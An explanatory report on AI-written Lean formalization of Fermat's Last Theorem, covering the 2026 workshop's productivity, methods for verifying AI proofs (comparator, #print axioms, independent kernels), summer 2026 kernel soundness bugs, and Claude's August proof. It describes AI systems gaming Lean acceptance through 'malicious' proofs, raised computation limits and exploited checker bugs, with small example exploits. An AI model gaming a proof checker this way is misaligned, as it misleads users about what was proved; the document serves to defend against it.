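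The earlier work included 744 pull requests from 57 authors by about the end of 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. Even if all 20,000 lines came from those pull requests, the average is only 27 lines each. Contributors had also been correcting and shortening old code and keeping up with changes to Mathlib, and a line count doesn't measure most of that work.

The largest correction is for the number of people. Twenty-five experts added 20,000 lines, or 800 lines each. If the project had previously had the equivalent of one full-time person, that person averaged 31 lines a day, and the workshop was 26 times as fast per person. If it had the equivalent of five, each averaged about 6 lines a day, and the workshop was 130 times as fast per person. The staffing was probably between these two levels, since Buzzard had PhD students and volunteers but also other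 duties. A speed-up of 26 to 130 times is still very large, but far less than 800 times.

Anatole Dedecker had raised a related objection in the sloplib thread. When Buzzard complained that progress on elliptic curves was slow, Dedecker asked whether it would be slow if the Lean community had even a portion of the money and people that AI companies have. A fair test would compare AI with human formalizers on the same budget. The workshop was not designed to do this, because it brought together more experts than the project usually had and gave them AI tools at the same time. Still, it would be hard to explain the doubling by the extra experts alone, because eight hundred lines of finished Lean in a day is far more than people normally write by hand, especially on technical material.

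### Why lines mislead

The participants themselves complained that the AI-written solutions were often too bulky and that people found the code hard to understand. A small example shows how this happens. The theorem about even numbers at the start of this account had a proof of one line. Here is another proof of it:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by
  have h1 : 2 * a = a + a := Nat.two_mul a
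  have h2 : 2 * b = b + b := Nat.two_mul b
  have h3 : 2 * (a + b) = (a + b) + (a + b) := Nat.two_mul (a + b)
  have h4 : (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b) := by omega
  rw [h1, h2, h3, h4]
```

Each line beginning with `have` proves a small fact, and the last line combines them. The proof is correct and the kernel accepts it, but it takes five lines because it doesn't use the distributive law, which was already in the library. An AI system that doesn't find the right lemma can often write a longer proof like this one instead, without penalty.

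In February, Buzzard guessed that AI proofs were about ten times as long as an expert's. The same month, Buran (2026), in *Autoformalization at scale*, asked why people were not routinely using AI to extend Lean libraries. Michael Rothgang replied that AI was decent at proving theorems but that its proofs were still much longer. Joseph Myers suspected that the factor of ten applied at several levels: individual proofs were ten times too long, there were ten times as many lemmas and definitions as the argument needed, and whole sections recurred in slightly different versions because nobody had stated the results generally enough. If these factors multiply, a development with n levels is 10ⁿ times too long.

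These are impressions, and the only firm figure available is lower. Math, Inc. used Gauss to shorten its sphere packing code from 500,000 lines to about 200,000, a factor of 2.5. An expert could presumably have shortened it further.

The choice of factor makes a great difference to the workshop's result:

| AI code is longer than an expert's by | The day's 20,000 lines are worth | Speed-up per person |
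|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 8,000 lines | 10 to 50 times |
| 10 times | 2,000 lines | 3 to 13 times |
| 100 times | 200 lines | None, or very little |

The middle row seems the most reasonable guess. Myers's compounding may well describe a huge development that AI writes without supervision, but at the workshop 25 experts could notice if the same theory appeared ten times. A speed-up of 3 to 13 times would still let a person with AI do in a month what used to take three months to a year.

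Long code also takes longer to check. Lean limits the computation allowed for each declaration, and Buzzard had seen AI systems raise the limit to 100 million units, 500 times the default, so that a clumsy proof would compile. The complete proof that Claude wrote in August is about six times as long as Mathlib but takes nearly 20 times as long to compile, according to Xena. Anthropic counts about 13 million lines in the proof, of which roughly 2.5 million are automatically generated boilerplate.

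Andrew Yang, who has done some of the hardest work on the Fermat project, asked in the sloplib thread what value a proof had if nobody could read or maintain it and nobody doubted the theorem anyway. Buzzard, who was thinking of the Langlands program, answered that such proofs could lead to new theorems in areas where people currently can't even state the questions in Lean, because Mathlib grows too slowly. On that view, bulky code is worth having as long as it helps AI reach the frontier of research, though it is less useful to a reader who wants to understand Fermat's Last Theorem.

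### Better measures of progress

One could count the gaps (`sorry`s) that people or machines have replaced with proofs. Unlike a line count, this measure doesn't depend on how long the proofs are. But gaps differ in size, and the count depends on how someone has divided up the work, so it works best within a fixed blueprint. A single `sorry` can stand for a routine calculation or for the whole modularity lifting theorem. A detailed plan for that theorem would replace one gap with hundreds, making the project look further from its goal even though it had made progress.

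The number of assumptions removed is a more robust measure for this project, because the final theorem will come with a list, which anyone can read, of the 1980s results it assumes. Each is a recognized theorem that mathematicians would consider an achievement to formalize. But assumptions also differ in how much work they take to remove. In the unit distance work, Aleph Prover removed all but two of its roughly 30 assumptions in about 33,000 lines, while Sol's proof without any assumptions took 1.2 million lines. Measured by the share of assumptions removed, the job would have seemed more than 90% finished in May.

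Definitions are harder to count and matter most for what Buzzard promised his funder. The natural test is whether Mathlib's reviewers accept them. In February Buzzard thought checking the important definitions by hand would not take much time. Chris Henson disagreed, saying he spent significant effort on any definition he knew AI had helped write. Henson works mostly on computer science, where there may be less agreement about the right definition. But Buzzard's experience with Hilbert modular forms two months later was closer to Henson's view.

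Reviewing code also takes much longer than writing it with AI. At Mathlib's average rate of growth, adding the workshop's 20,000 lines would take four weeks even if the library's reviewers looked at nothing else, and more than 2,000 contributions were already waiting. Myers pointed out that half the work on a contribution may come after its author submits it. For code that has to go into Mathlib, a tenfold speed-up in writing would then cut the total time by less than half. For example, if writing and review each take ten days, the total would fall from twenty days to eleven.

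72news.ru measures the code only in lines and does not break the figures down by subject or by the tool that wrote them, so readers cannot tell from the doubling how many gaps were closed, assumptions removed or definitions written. The most informative sign of progress would have been a statement of the modularity lifting theorem in Lean, with definitions that number theorists had read and approved. The statement and its definitions might take only a few hundred lines.

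### What "ten times" could mean

As 72news.ru reports it, Buzzard's "ten times" remark was about how far AI had come in the two years since the project began. He had always privately expected to succeed, but AI had become so good that the original plan now struck him as ridiculous, and his instinct was to do something ten times better instead.

Buzzard had sounded much more cautious a few months before. In the introduction to his Exeter slides in April, he said he would discuss how autoformalization might help "further along the line", and he built his plans for the year around lectures and a blueprint. In the spring he also said in Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that* that a tool able to handle Fermat's Last Theorem quickly could emerge within five years, but by July he was talking as if it had nearly arrived.

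If "ten times" refers to the amount of mathematics, it means about 1,500 pages, since the original target was around 150. The full proof is 13 to 20 times as long as the original target, so 1,500 pages would be between half and three quarters of it. The project would then have to formalize most of what it had planned to assume, perhaps leaving out one or two of the largest items, such as the analysis behind cyclic base change. This fits Logos's proposal to have AI formalize the prerequisites.

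The full proof may take less than 13 times as much effort as the original job, because some of the background is textbook material. But the background also includes the theory of Shimura varieties, and in April Buzzard thought its definitions were beyond AI.

If the project could keep up the pace of its best day, formalizing 1,500 pages would take about 20 days at the textbook's 260 lines a page (390,000 lines in total), or a little over a year at the sphere packing proofs' 5,000 lines a page (7.5 million lines). The full proof would take between one month and two years. The longer estimate looks more realistic in hindsight, since Claude's complete proof runs to about 13 million lines, although it follows the 1995 route. Even at two years, the project would have finished before the grant ends in September 2029. Buzzard could not have kept 25 experts in London for that long, but by July it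 was no longer clear that he would need them.

"Ten times" could instead refer to speed. Reducing Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s in six months rather than five years would be a tenfold improvement, and the estimate of 3 to 13 times as much work per person makes it conceivable. But that inference assumes that every part of the job speeds up equally. Somebody also has to settle the definitions, complete the list of assumptions and check that each assumption matches the literature. These parts would be the riskiest for Buzzard to hurry, because an error in them can make the whole reduction worthless.

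A third possibility is to keep the schedule and use AI to write the long proofs, so that the project can extend its theory of automorphic forms beyond weight 2, to the generality that research in the Langlands program requires. This would serve Buzzard's wider aims best, but it would also create the most work for human reviewers, because other mathematicians would have to rely on the definitions.

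Buzzard was describing an instinct and may not have had an exact comparison in mind. The first reading was tested soonest, when Anthropic set Claude to work on the entire proof on 7 August, four weeks after the workshop ended.

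## Checking AI-written Lean code

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were writing Lean much faster than anyone could read it, so Buzzard had to decide whether to believe proofs he had mostly not read. Lean's kernel makes it possible to believe a proof without reading it, but a file can compile without proving what it seems to prove.

The Lean developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are constructed to mislead the user or exploit a bug. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. An AI can produce a malicious proof without intending to deceive anyone. If an AI's developers reward it whenever Lean accepts its output, it may find a way to get Lean to accept output that doesn't prove the theorem, and the user can't know in advance whether it has.

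### The checks in order

The first step is to compile the code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can read and change. Lean is a programming language, and a file can run arbitrary commands while it compiles. Without a sandbox, it could delete the user's documents or tamper with the tools that are supposed to check it, which would make any later check on that machine meaningless.

Then compile the code. This catches unfinished proofs and tactics that fail. It also catches most bugs in the tactics themselves, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. In the editor, two blue ticks appear beside a theorem that has passed. But the ticks cover only the theorem's own proof, and that proof may use another theorem that has a gap:

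```lean
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry

theorem silly : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper

#print axioms silly
-- 'silly' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean warns about `helper` but gives `silly` its ticks. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap, because Lean treats every `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`. An ordinary proof should list at most Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
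- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any type that has one. Lean uses this to derive that every statement is either true or false.
- `Quot.sound`: related elements become equal in a quotient, as 1 and 6 do in the whole numbers modulo 5.

Any other name on the list is an extra assumption. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an example. The security company used GPT-5.6 to find a fault in a Lean function that extracts pieces of strings. By the function's logical definition, a one-byte piece taken from an astronomically distant position is empty, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty, and by native evaluation, which runs compiled code, that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company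 got a tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with blue ticks. `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom, which showed that the proof relied on Lean's compiler. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the function within five days.

A determined author can fool `#print axioms` too. In September 2023, Buzzard posted a proof of `False` on the Lean forum for which the command reported no axioms (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023). He called this "not ideal" and immediately thought of his own future proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A separate program that rechecks stored proofs with the kernel, such as `lean4checker`, can detect such tricks.

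The next step is to read the final theorem and every definition it uses. A wrong definition can make a theorem trivial, and so can Lean's flexible notation:

```lean
import Mathlib

notation "FermatLastTheorem" => True

theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := trivial
```

Mathlib has a correct definition called `FermatLastTheorem`, but the `notation` line makes Lean read that name as `True`. The proof is then valid and uses no axioms. The trick is obvious here, but it wouldn't be if the line were in one of several thousand imported files.

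### Comparator and nanoda

Comparator is a tool for this problem. The user writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem and has a `sorry` in place of the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem it could be this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := sorry
```

The AI system supplies a "solution" file with a theorem of the same name and a full proof. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes what happens next:

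1. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results as data.
2. It checks that the two theorems have the same statement and that every definition the statement depends on is the same in both files. This catches the notation trick, because one statement is `True` and the other is not.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the user has permitted.
4. It passes the exported proof through the kernel, out of reach of any code in the solution.

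The user must not have compiled the solution in the same place beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. Anyone who wants to experiment with the code first should use a different machine.

In February 2026 Austin Hatfield described a simpler checker that rejected any proof containing one of 19 banned words, such as `sorry`, and then listed the axioms. Johan Commelin replied in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) that comparator was the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. A list of banned words catches only the tricks its author thought of. The `notation` example contains no `sorry` and no extra axiom, so it would pass unless the list banned `notation`.

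Comparator is much less useful when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge has a blank meant for "true" or "false" and requires a proof that a conjecture is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. A solver can enter the conjecture itself. Comparator accepts this because every statement is equivalent to itself, but the answer doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. Comparator's developers therefore advise a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a solution supplies a definition. Buzzard's challenge about Jacobians also leaves definitions open, but it requires theorems that rule out the most trivial answers.

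The last step is to recheck the proof with a different kernel, in case the official one has a bug. Comparator can pass the export to nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust.

If all these checks succeed, the theorem in the challenge file follows from the permitted axioms, barring bugs in the tools or the sandbox. A person still has to judge whether the challenge file states the intended theorem.

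### The counterexample of 11 July

The day after the London workshop, Buzzard did a quick version of this check on an answer to a question of Grothendieck's about finite flat group schemes. He had just asked Logos to formalize their theory.

Lagrange's theorem implies that if a finite group has m elements, then multiplying m copies of any element together gives the identity. Mathematicians say that m kills the group. Grothendieck wondered whether the same is true of every finite flat group scheme (Schoof 2017, *Is a finite locally free group scheme killed by its order?*). The order of a group scheme is its number of solutions, counted with multiplicity. For the equation xᵖ = 1 the answer is yes, because the order is p and the pth power of every solution is 1. Grothendieck remarked in his seminar on group schemes in the early 1960s that it would be interesting to find a general proof.

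In 1969, Pierre Deligne found a proof for commutative group schemes by adapting a short argument about ordinary commutative groups. Let P be the product of all m elements of such a group, and let y be any element. Multiplying every element by y only reorders the list, so the product is still P. Gathering the m copies of y shows that the product is also yᵐP. Hence yᵐP = P, and yᵐ is the identity. A group scheme may not have enough solutions in a given number system to form such a product, so Deligne replaced P with a norm, computed as a determinant. The argument fails when the order of multiplication matters, because one can no longer gather the copies of y.

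For noncommutative group schemes, the answer depends on the number system that contains the equations' coefficients. Mathematicians knew that the answer was yes if the system has no nilpotents, which are nonzero elements with a power equal to zero. The whole numbers have none, but in the whole numbers modulo 4, 2 is nilpotent because 2 × 2 = 0. In 2001 Schoof proved that the answer is also yes for some systems with simple nilpotents, including the whole numbers modulo 4. Torti, in *Lagrange’s theorem for a class of finite flat group schemes*, later added another noncommutative family. A counterexample therefore had to be noncommutative and defined over a system with more complicated nilpotents. Its order had to be at least 4, because group schemes of prime order are commutative.

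On Saturday 11 July, a correspondent called Akhil told Buzzard that OpenAI's Sol had found a counterexample and sent him a 12-page PDF. Buzzard replied at once that he was not reading informal mathematics written by AI, and asked for the whole argument in Lean. He had reason to be wary, because he had missed a false claim in the workshop PDF.

Four hours later Akhil wrote again to say that Fable, an Anthropic model, had formalized everything. The file had 1,076 lines. Buzzard scanned it to make sure that it would not delete the files on his hard drive, and satisfied himself that it contained only theorems. Then he compiled it on his laptop. As he recounts in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, it took him under five minutes to confirm three things:

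- The theorem's statement used only concepts from Mathlib.
- The statement was that a counterexample exists.
- The proof compiled.

He then knew that there is a group scheme of order 4 that 4 does not kill. He had once spent a week working hard on the problem himself. At his suggestion, Akhil submitted the counterexample to Mathlib.

Buzzard didn't need to follow the argument or know what the group scheme looks like. The statement was short because a finite flat group scheme is essentially a Hopf algebra, an algebra of functions with extra maps that encode the group law. Mathlib already had a definition of Hopf algebras that its reviewers had checked, so Buzzard could trust that `HopfAlgebra` had its usual mathematical meaning.

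The counterexample does not affect the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The group schemes that come from the p-torsion of an elliptic curve are commutative, so Deligne's theorem covers them.

### Why new definitions slow the check down

If Mathlib had lacked Hopf algebras, Fable would have had to define them, and Buzzard would have had to read the definition and everything it depended on. That might have added an hour. Reading the definitions of objects in the Langlands program can take much longer.

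In February 2026 Justin Asher posted an AI-written definition of a reductive group on the Lean forum. The thread in the Zulip Chat Archive shows how much work it took to judge. Buzzard asked an expert named Conrad which definition was best over a general field, and Conrad recommended the one in Armand Borel's textbook *Linear algebraic groups*. That definition requires the unipotent radical to be trivial after one enlarges the field. Buzzard looked up the unipotent radical in Conrad's notes, where the definition relies on a notion of dimension and on a definition of "unipotent" from a few pages earlier. He then went back to the AI-written file and concluded that its definition was "no good".

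Comparator would not have helped, because it can only confirm that the solution uses the same definitions as the challenge. Somebody still has to read the challenge's definitions. Lean's developers use comparator to verify solutions on their AI formalization leaderboard, and they try to avoid this issue by favoring problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of extra setup.

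Buzzard's reduction to the 1980s would need many more pages than that. Its challenge file would have to state every theorem that the reduction assumes and define all the objects in those statements, such as Hilbert modular forms. Comparator could confirm that a solution derives Fermat's Last Theorem from exactly those assumptions. It would not detect an assumption that was false because somebody had left out a condition, so specialists would have to compare each one with the literature. They would need to do this only once, because anyone could then test an AI-written proof against the approved file without rereading the definitions.

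A complete proof has no assumptions to compare with the literature, so the single-theorem challenge file above is enough. Buzzard writes on Xena that he compiled Claude's complete proof and ran comparator on it successfully, and nobody had to read the code first.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

All of this depends on the kernel. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a `sorry`-free Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture, a famous open problem, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof exploited a bug in the kernel, so it did not refute the conjecture.

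The bug concerned inductive types, which one defines by listing the ways to build their members. Here is a harmless example with the features that mattered:

```lean
inductive Tagged (label : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | mk : α → Tagged label α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged 5 Tree → Tree
```

A member of `Tagged 5 Tree` is a tree with the label 5 attached. The definition of `Tree` is nested, because `Tree` appears inside another inductive type, `Tagged`. To process a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of `Tagged` specialized to trees. The label is a phantom parameter, meaning that none of the data inside a tagged tree refers to it, so the copy omitted the 5 and the kernel never checked that the label was a natural number.

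If someone types nonsense in place of the 5, Lean normally catches it before the definition reaches the kernel. But Lean code can also send a definition to the kernel directly, so a program could put an ill-typed expression in the unchecked place and use it to prove `False`, from which both the Collatz conjecture and its negation follow.

According to Leo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of `False` on 28 July and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and new versions of Lean followed. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program and not in Lean's logic.

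Comparator did not protect against this bug, though it did protect against one that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol and that the developers had fixed six days earlier, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. A malicious program could exploit Hulin's bug only from within the kernel's process, and comparator runs the two in separate processes. Kumar's proof worked through the exported data, which comparator passed to the faulty kernel. The reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* list fixes for five soundness bugs, including these two, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five affected people who used comparator without a second kernel.

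Other proof checkers have had such bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about Kumar's proof, mentions Isabelle among them. By 2026, AI had become able to help find these bugs. This is good for Lean if people report what they find, as Kumar, Gopinathan and Hulin did, but a system searching for a proof might find a bug instead.

The bug gave little reason to doubt the Grothendieck counterexample, even though Buzzard had compiled it before the fix. The bug can be exploited only if a file contains a program that sends a definition straight to the kernel, and Buzzard had satisfied himself that the counterexample file contained only theorems. Nobody can scan a million lines like that, so longer proofs need to be checked with an independent kernel.

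### What independent kernels add

Nanoda did not have the bug, because it checked the label. But Kumar's proof also passed an older version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, that version did not check the name of the structure's type. Kumar's proof contained an expression that the official kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report.

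Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models strong enough to find them had become available.

De Moura concludes that checking proofs with independent kernels still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* give the same advice. An old version is dangerous because its bugs are public, and an AI system can read about them.

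A second kernel is also less useful if its author copied the first. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is translated from the official kernel's. Running both would not have caught the bug. Adding more kernels also would not catch a flaw in Lean's logic, because they all implement that logic.

By late November 2026 many more checkers were available, and Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test site, was comparing 36 of them, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX. The official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite, but nine checkers accepted at least one. A second check by one of those nine would be less reliable than one by nanoda. A second check takes little computing time. The official kernel needed about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, nanoda needed 16,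 and the fastest checker took about one.

That month Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR, dozens of people compiled it separately and obtained the same exported proof. They then ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on the export rather than the source files, so that malicious code in those files could not interfere. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The Lean and Mathlib organizations also confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, which a kernel cannot check. Loeffler's earlier oversight had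 concerned this same statement.

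## What the complete proof of August 2026 changed for the project

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for AI formalization, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. A small team started a run in the early hours of 7 August 2026, and Claude finished a complete proof at 10 pm New York time on 17 August. Lean 4.33.0, with fixes for the summer's kernel bugs, came out on 10 August, three days into the run.

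The proof consists of 29,511 theorems, with about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proofs, in about 13 million lines of Lean. It assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic emailed Buzzard, who was at a music festival in Wales with poor phone reception. He did not recognize the sender and assumed the message was from a crank. As he recounts on Xena, he heard the news a week later, while going through nearly 1,000 unread emails. Anthropic announced the proof on 4 September.

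### How the agents shared the work

Claude's first attempts had failed. Anthropic says the agents had some early success but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia lab that Peng belongs to, says they also duplicated work. In the successful run, dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel using Prove2Me, an open formalization platform that Peng had built with colleagues.

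Agents can divide up a formal proof by filling in the `sorry`s in an outline kept in shared files, but this stops working when there are many agents, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me*. Whenever one agent changes a file, Lean has to recompile the files that depend on it, and agents that edit the same files get in each other's way.

Prove2Me keeps each statement separate from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement once it is on the platform. A proof can rely on any other statement there, even an unproved one. If an agent proves theorem A from statements B and C, other agents can find B and C on a shared graph and work on them without downloading or compiling A. Once B and C have proofs, the platform marks A as proved. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so that agents can search for an existing result before trying to prove it. The graph resembles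 Buzzard's top-down blueprint, except that every reduction from one statement to simpler ones has a Lean proof.

To avoid wasting time on false statements, the agents usually reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. An hour and a half before the end of the run, one agent objected to a statement that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer had assumed that two maps F and G into an abelian variety must be equal if rF = rG for some whole number r. But if P is a nonzero point with rP = 0, then F and F + P are different maps, and multiplying either by r gives the same result. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. On the same day, another false lemma passed one review before a second agent found a counterexample. In April Bin Dong had asked Buzzard whether AI could notice wrong definitions. Claude's agents did much of this work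 for one another, though not always at the first attempt.

It is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the platform. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that the platform was the only variable, because the same agents failed without Prove2Me and succeeded with it. Anthropic's announcement does not go that far. It doesn't say which model made the failed attempts, and those attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate, so the successful run had something like 700,000 lines that the first attempt lacked. Chen and colleagues say that in their own smaller projects they cannot separate the effect of the platform from that of stronger models. The first attempts did fail because of poor coordination, though, which the platform was built to address.

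### What Claude took from people

People on Anthropic's team wrote the one-line statement of the goal but no other Lean and no mathematics. Peng's instructions were about priorities. For example, he told the agents that Jacobians sounded important and that they should finish Mazur's theorem soon.

Claude relied heavily on earlier human work. It followed the 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, built on Mathlib, and drew directly on Buzzard's project. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's timeline of the run, the opening reduction follows the project's blueprint, and Claude adapted 106 files from the project and from an earlier formalization of the theorem for regular primes.

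The adapted files make up less than 0.2% of the proof's 60,474 files, but some of them matter more than that figure suggests. About two weeks after the run, the team asked Claude to compare its proof with the Imperial project. Claude's list of what it had added beyond Mathlib included the rings that parametrize lifts of a Galois representation and Taylor–Wiles patching, the central technique in the proof that R = T. Claude said this code was partly adapted from the Imperial project's files. Andrew Yang had formalized a version of R = T for the minimal case by 2025, so some of the code is probably his. He also co-wrote the work on regular primes.

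Claude might well have managed without these files, given how much else it wrote in 11 days. But its use of them shows that human-written code was still valuable in August 2026, even to an AI system that could produce over a million lines a day.

### Why no exponent is missing

Claude's argument about the Frey curve covers only prime exponents from 17 up. The limit comes from the part of Mazur's work that shows that the Frey representation is irreducible. A reducible representation would lead to a rational point on a certain modular curve. The modular curve has two special points, called cusps. Mazur's argument shows that the difference between the cusps would then have to be zero in a quotient of the curve's Jacobian. But the order of that difference is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms:

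| p | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p − 1)/12 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| Order of the difference | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

An element of order 1 is zero, so there is no contradiction for 5, 7 and 13. From 17 up, the fraction is greater than 1, so its numerator is also greater than 1 and the argument works. It also works for 11, but the proof doesn't need that case.

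The formalization for regular primes covers the smaller exponents. It follows Kummer's idea of factorizing aᵖ + bᵖ using the pth roots of 1. The number system that contains these roots may not have unique factorization into primes, and its class number measures how badly this fails. A prime p is regular if it does not divide the class number. For p = 23 the class number is 3, so unique factorization fails but 23 is still regular. The smallest irregular prime is 37, where the class number is 37.

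The older formalization therefore covers the exponents 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, Claude's argument covers 37 and all larger primes, and both cover the primes from 17 to 31. Mathlib already had a proof for exponent 4, so the theorem is proved for every exponent greater than 2.

### Buzzard's challenges and forecasts

The first of Buzzard's two challenges in April was to autoformalize Mazur's theorem. He underestimated Claude, and so did the agents working on the proof. On the morning of 11 August, the fifth day, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument. By about 3:30 that afternoon they had cut the estimate to between a few days and a week, and they finished at about 9:40 that evening. They misjudged other parts too. One agent expected a step in the Langlands–Tunnell argument to take weeks, but another closed it in two hours and sixteen minutes.

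The last piece of the Mazur part was one of the deep theorems in the 1977 paper, that the quotient of the Jacobian has only finitely many rational points. Buzzard had said that the proof would need integral models of modular curves, which Mathlib lacked. By that morning Claude was already working with the reduction of such a curve modulo p, which consists of two lines glued together at finitely many points, so it had handled this difficulty. Claude proved the case needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, which was the reason for posing the challenge. It did not prove Mazur's full theorem, which lists every possible group of rational torsion points on an elliptic curve over the rational numbers.

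The second challenge was to define the moduli spaces of PEL abelian varieties, each with its universal abelian variety. Buzzard had told his audience in Exeter that all known proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem need these spaces. The 1995 route needs only special cases. Modular curves are the simplest case, and Claude built them and their Jacobians.

Ribet's level-lowering theorem is a harder example because its proof uses Shimura curves, whose points correspond to two-dimensional abelian varieties on which a quaternion algebra acts. In the published excerpts from its reasoning, Claude works with abelian schemes that have a quaternionic action and a level structure, and with Drinfeld's p-adic upper half-plane, a standard tool for studying Shimura curves. Claude therefore seems to have dealt with this case as far as Ribet's argument required.

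Claude does not list a general definition among its additions to Mathlib. According to the repository's documentation, the named theorems are restricted versions and should not be cited as formalizations of the general classical results. Buzzard had asked for a definition, but Claude needed only a proof, so it could mostly avoid the second challenge. Somebody still needs to define the general moduli spaces in a form that number theorists can use.

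Here is how the rest of what Buzzard said in April turned out:

| Expectation in April 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The project will reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s by 2029 | Still open for the modern route |
| No visible path to the full proof by 2029 | Claude finished one in August 2026 |
| AI optimists will say that it will all be done within a year | They were right, with more than seven months to spare |
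| AI cannot yet write the complex missing definitions | Claude wrote enough of them for its own proof, but not for general use |

Buzzard had also long expected trouble from analysis. When he announced the grant in October 2023, he could not see a way to avoid the trace formula, a difficult tool from harmonic analysis (Elektrine, 2023). Claude took the older route, through the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, whose usual proof depends on that kind of analysis. The theorem was one of the last big pieces Claude proved, on the morning of 17 August. Mathlib's weakness in analysis was a good reason for people to choose the modern route, but it did not stop an AI system from finishing the older one.

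### How Anthropic and Buzzard checked it

Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes the statements that the proof relies on. A fault in the platform could therefore have let two statements rely on each other, so that both looked proved when neither was. On the night the run ended, one agent told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 proofs outside the platform. A day later the team built them as a single Lean project, in which such circular reasoning is impossible.

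Anthropic then ran comparator and the independent kernel nanoda on the released files, and both accepted the proof. Anthropic had made small changes to nanoda for speed, which it says did not affect the rules for checking proofs. The team also moved the code from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, which has the fixes for the July bugs.

Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran comparator, using a machine that Anthropic let him use. According to The Next Web, he also looked for signs of cheating. He had scanned the Grothendieck counterexample for hidden programs but could not do the same with 13 million lines, so he asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it flagged and found that they defined a convenient tactic and contained nothing suspicious.

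This check works only if the agent missed nothing, but any exploit it missed would also have had to get past nanoda. Buzzard also mentions that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness problems in the version used. He considers it extremely unlikely that a hack completed the proof, since the code plainly develops the mathematics that the proof needs.

### What Buzzard made of the proof

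Buzzard wrote on Xena that we learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the formalization, because as far as he could tell it follows the early literature faithfully and adds nothing. That is fair for the theorem itself, which hardly anyone doubted. But the formalization is somewhat reassuring about the literature, because Claude had to supply every step of a long argument from the 1990s, along with the older results behind it, and the argument held up.

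That reassurance does not extend to the modern route. Buzzard expects autoformalization to expose papers that assume results "known to the experts". His project depends on such a result, the exact form of the modularity lifting theorem it needs, and Claude's proof does not fill that gap.

Buzzard was much more impressed by what the proof showed about AI. If a group of agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, he argued, people will soon formalize new research as it appears, and refereeing will become far less painful. He also argued that machines will be able to check the literature of the Langlands program and flag incomplete arguments, which will show whether his worries about it are justified.

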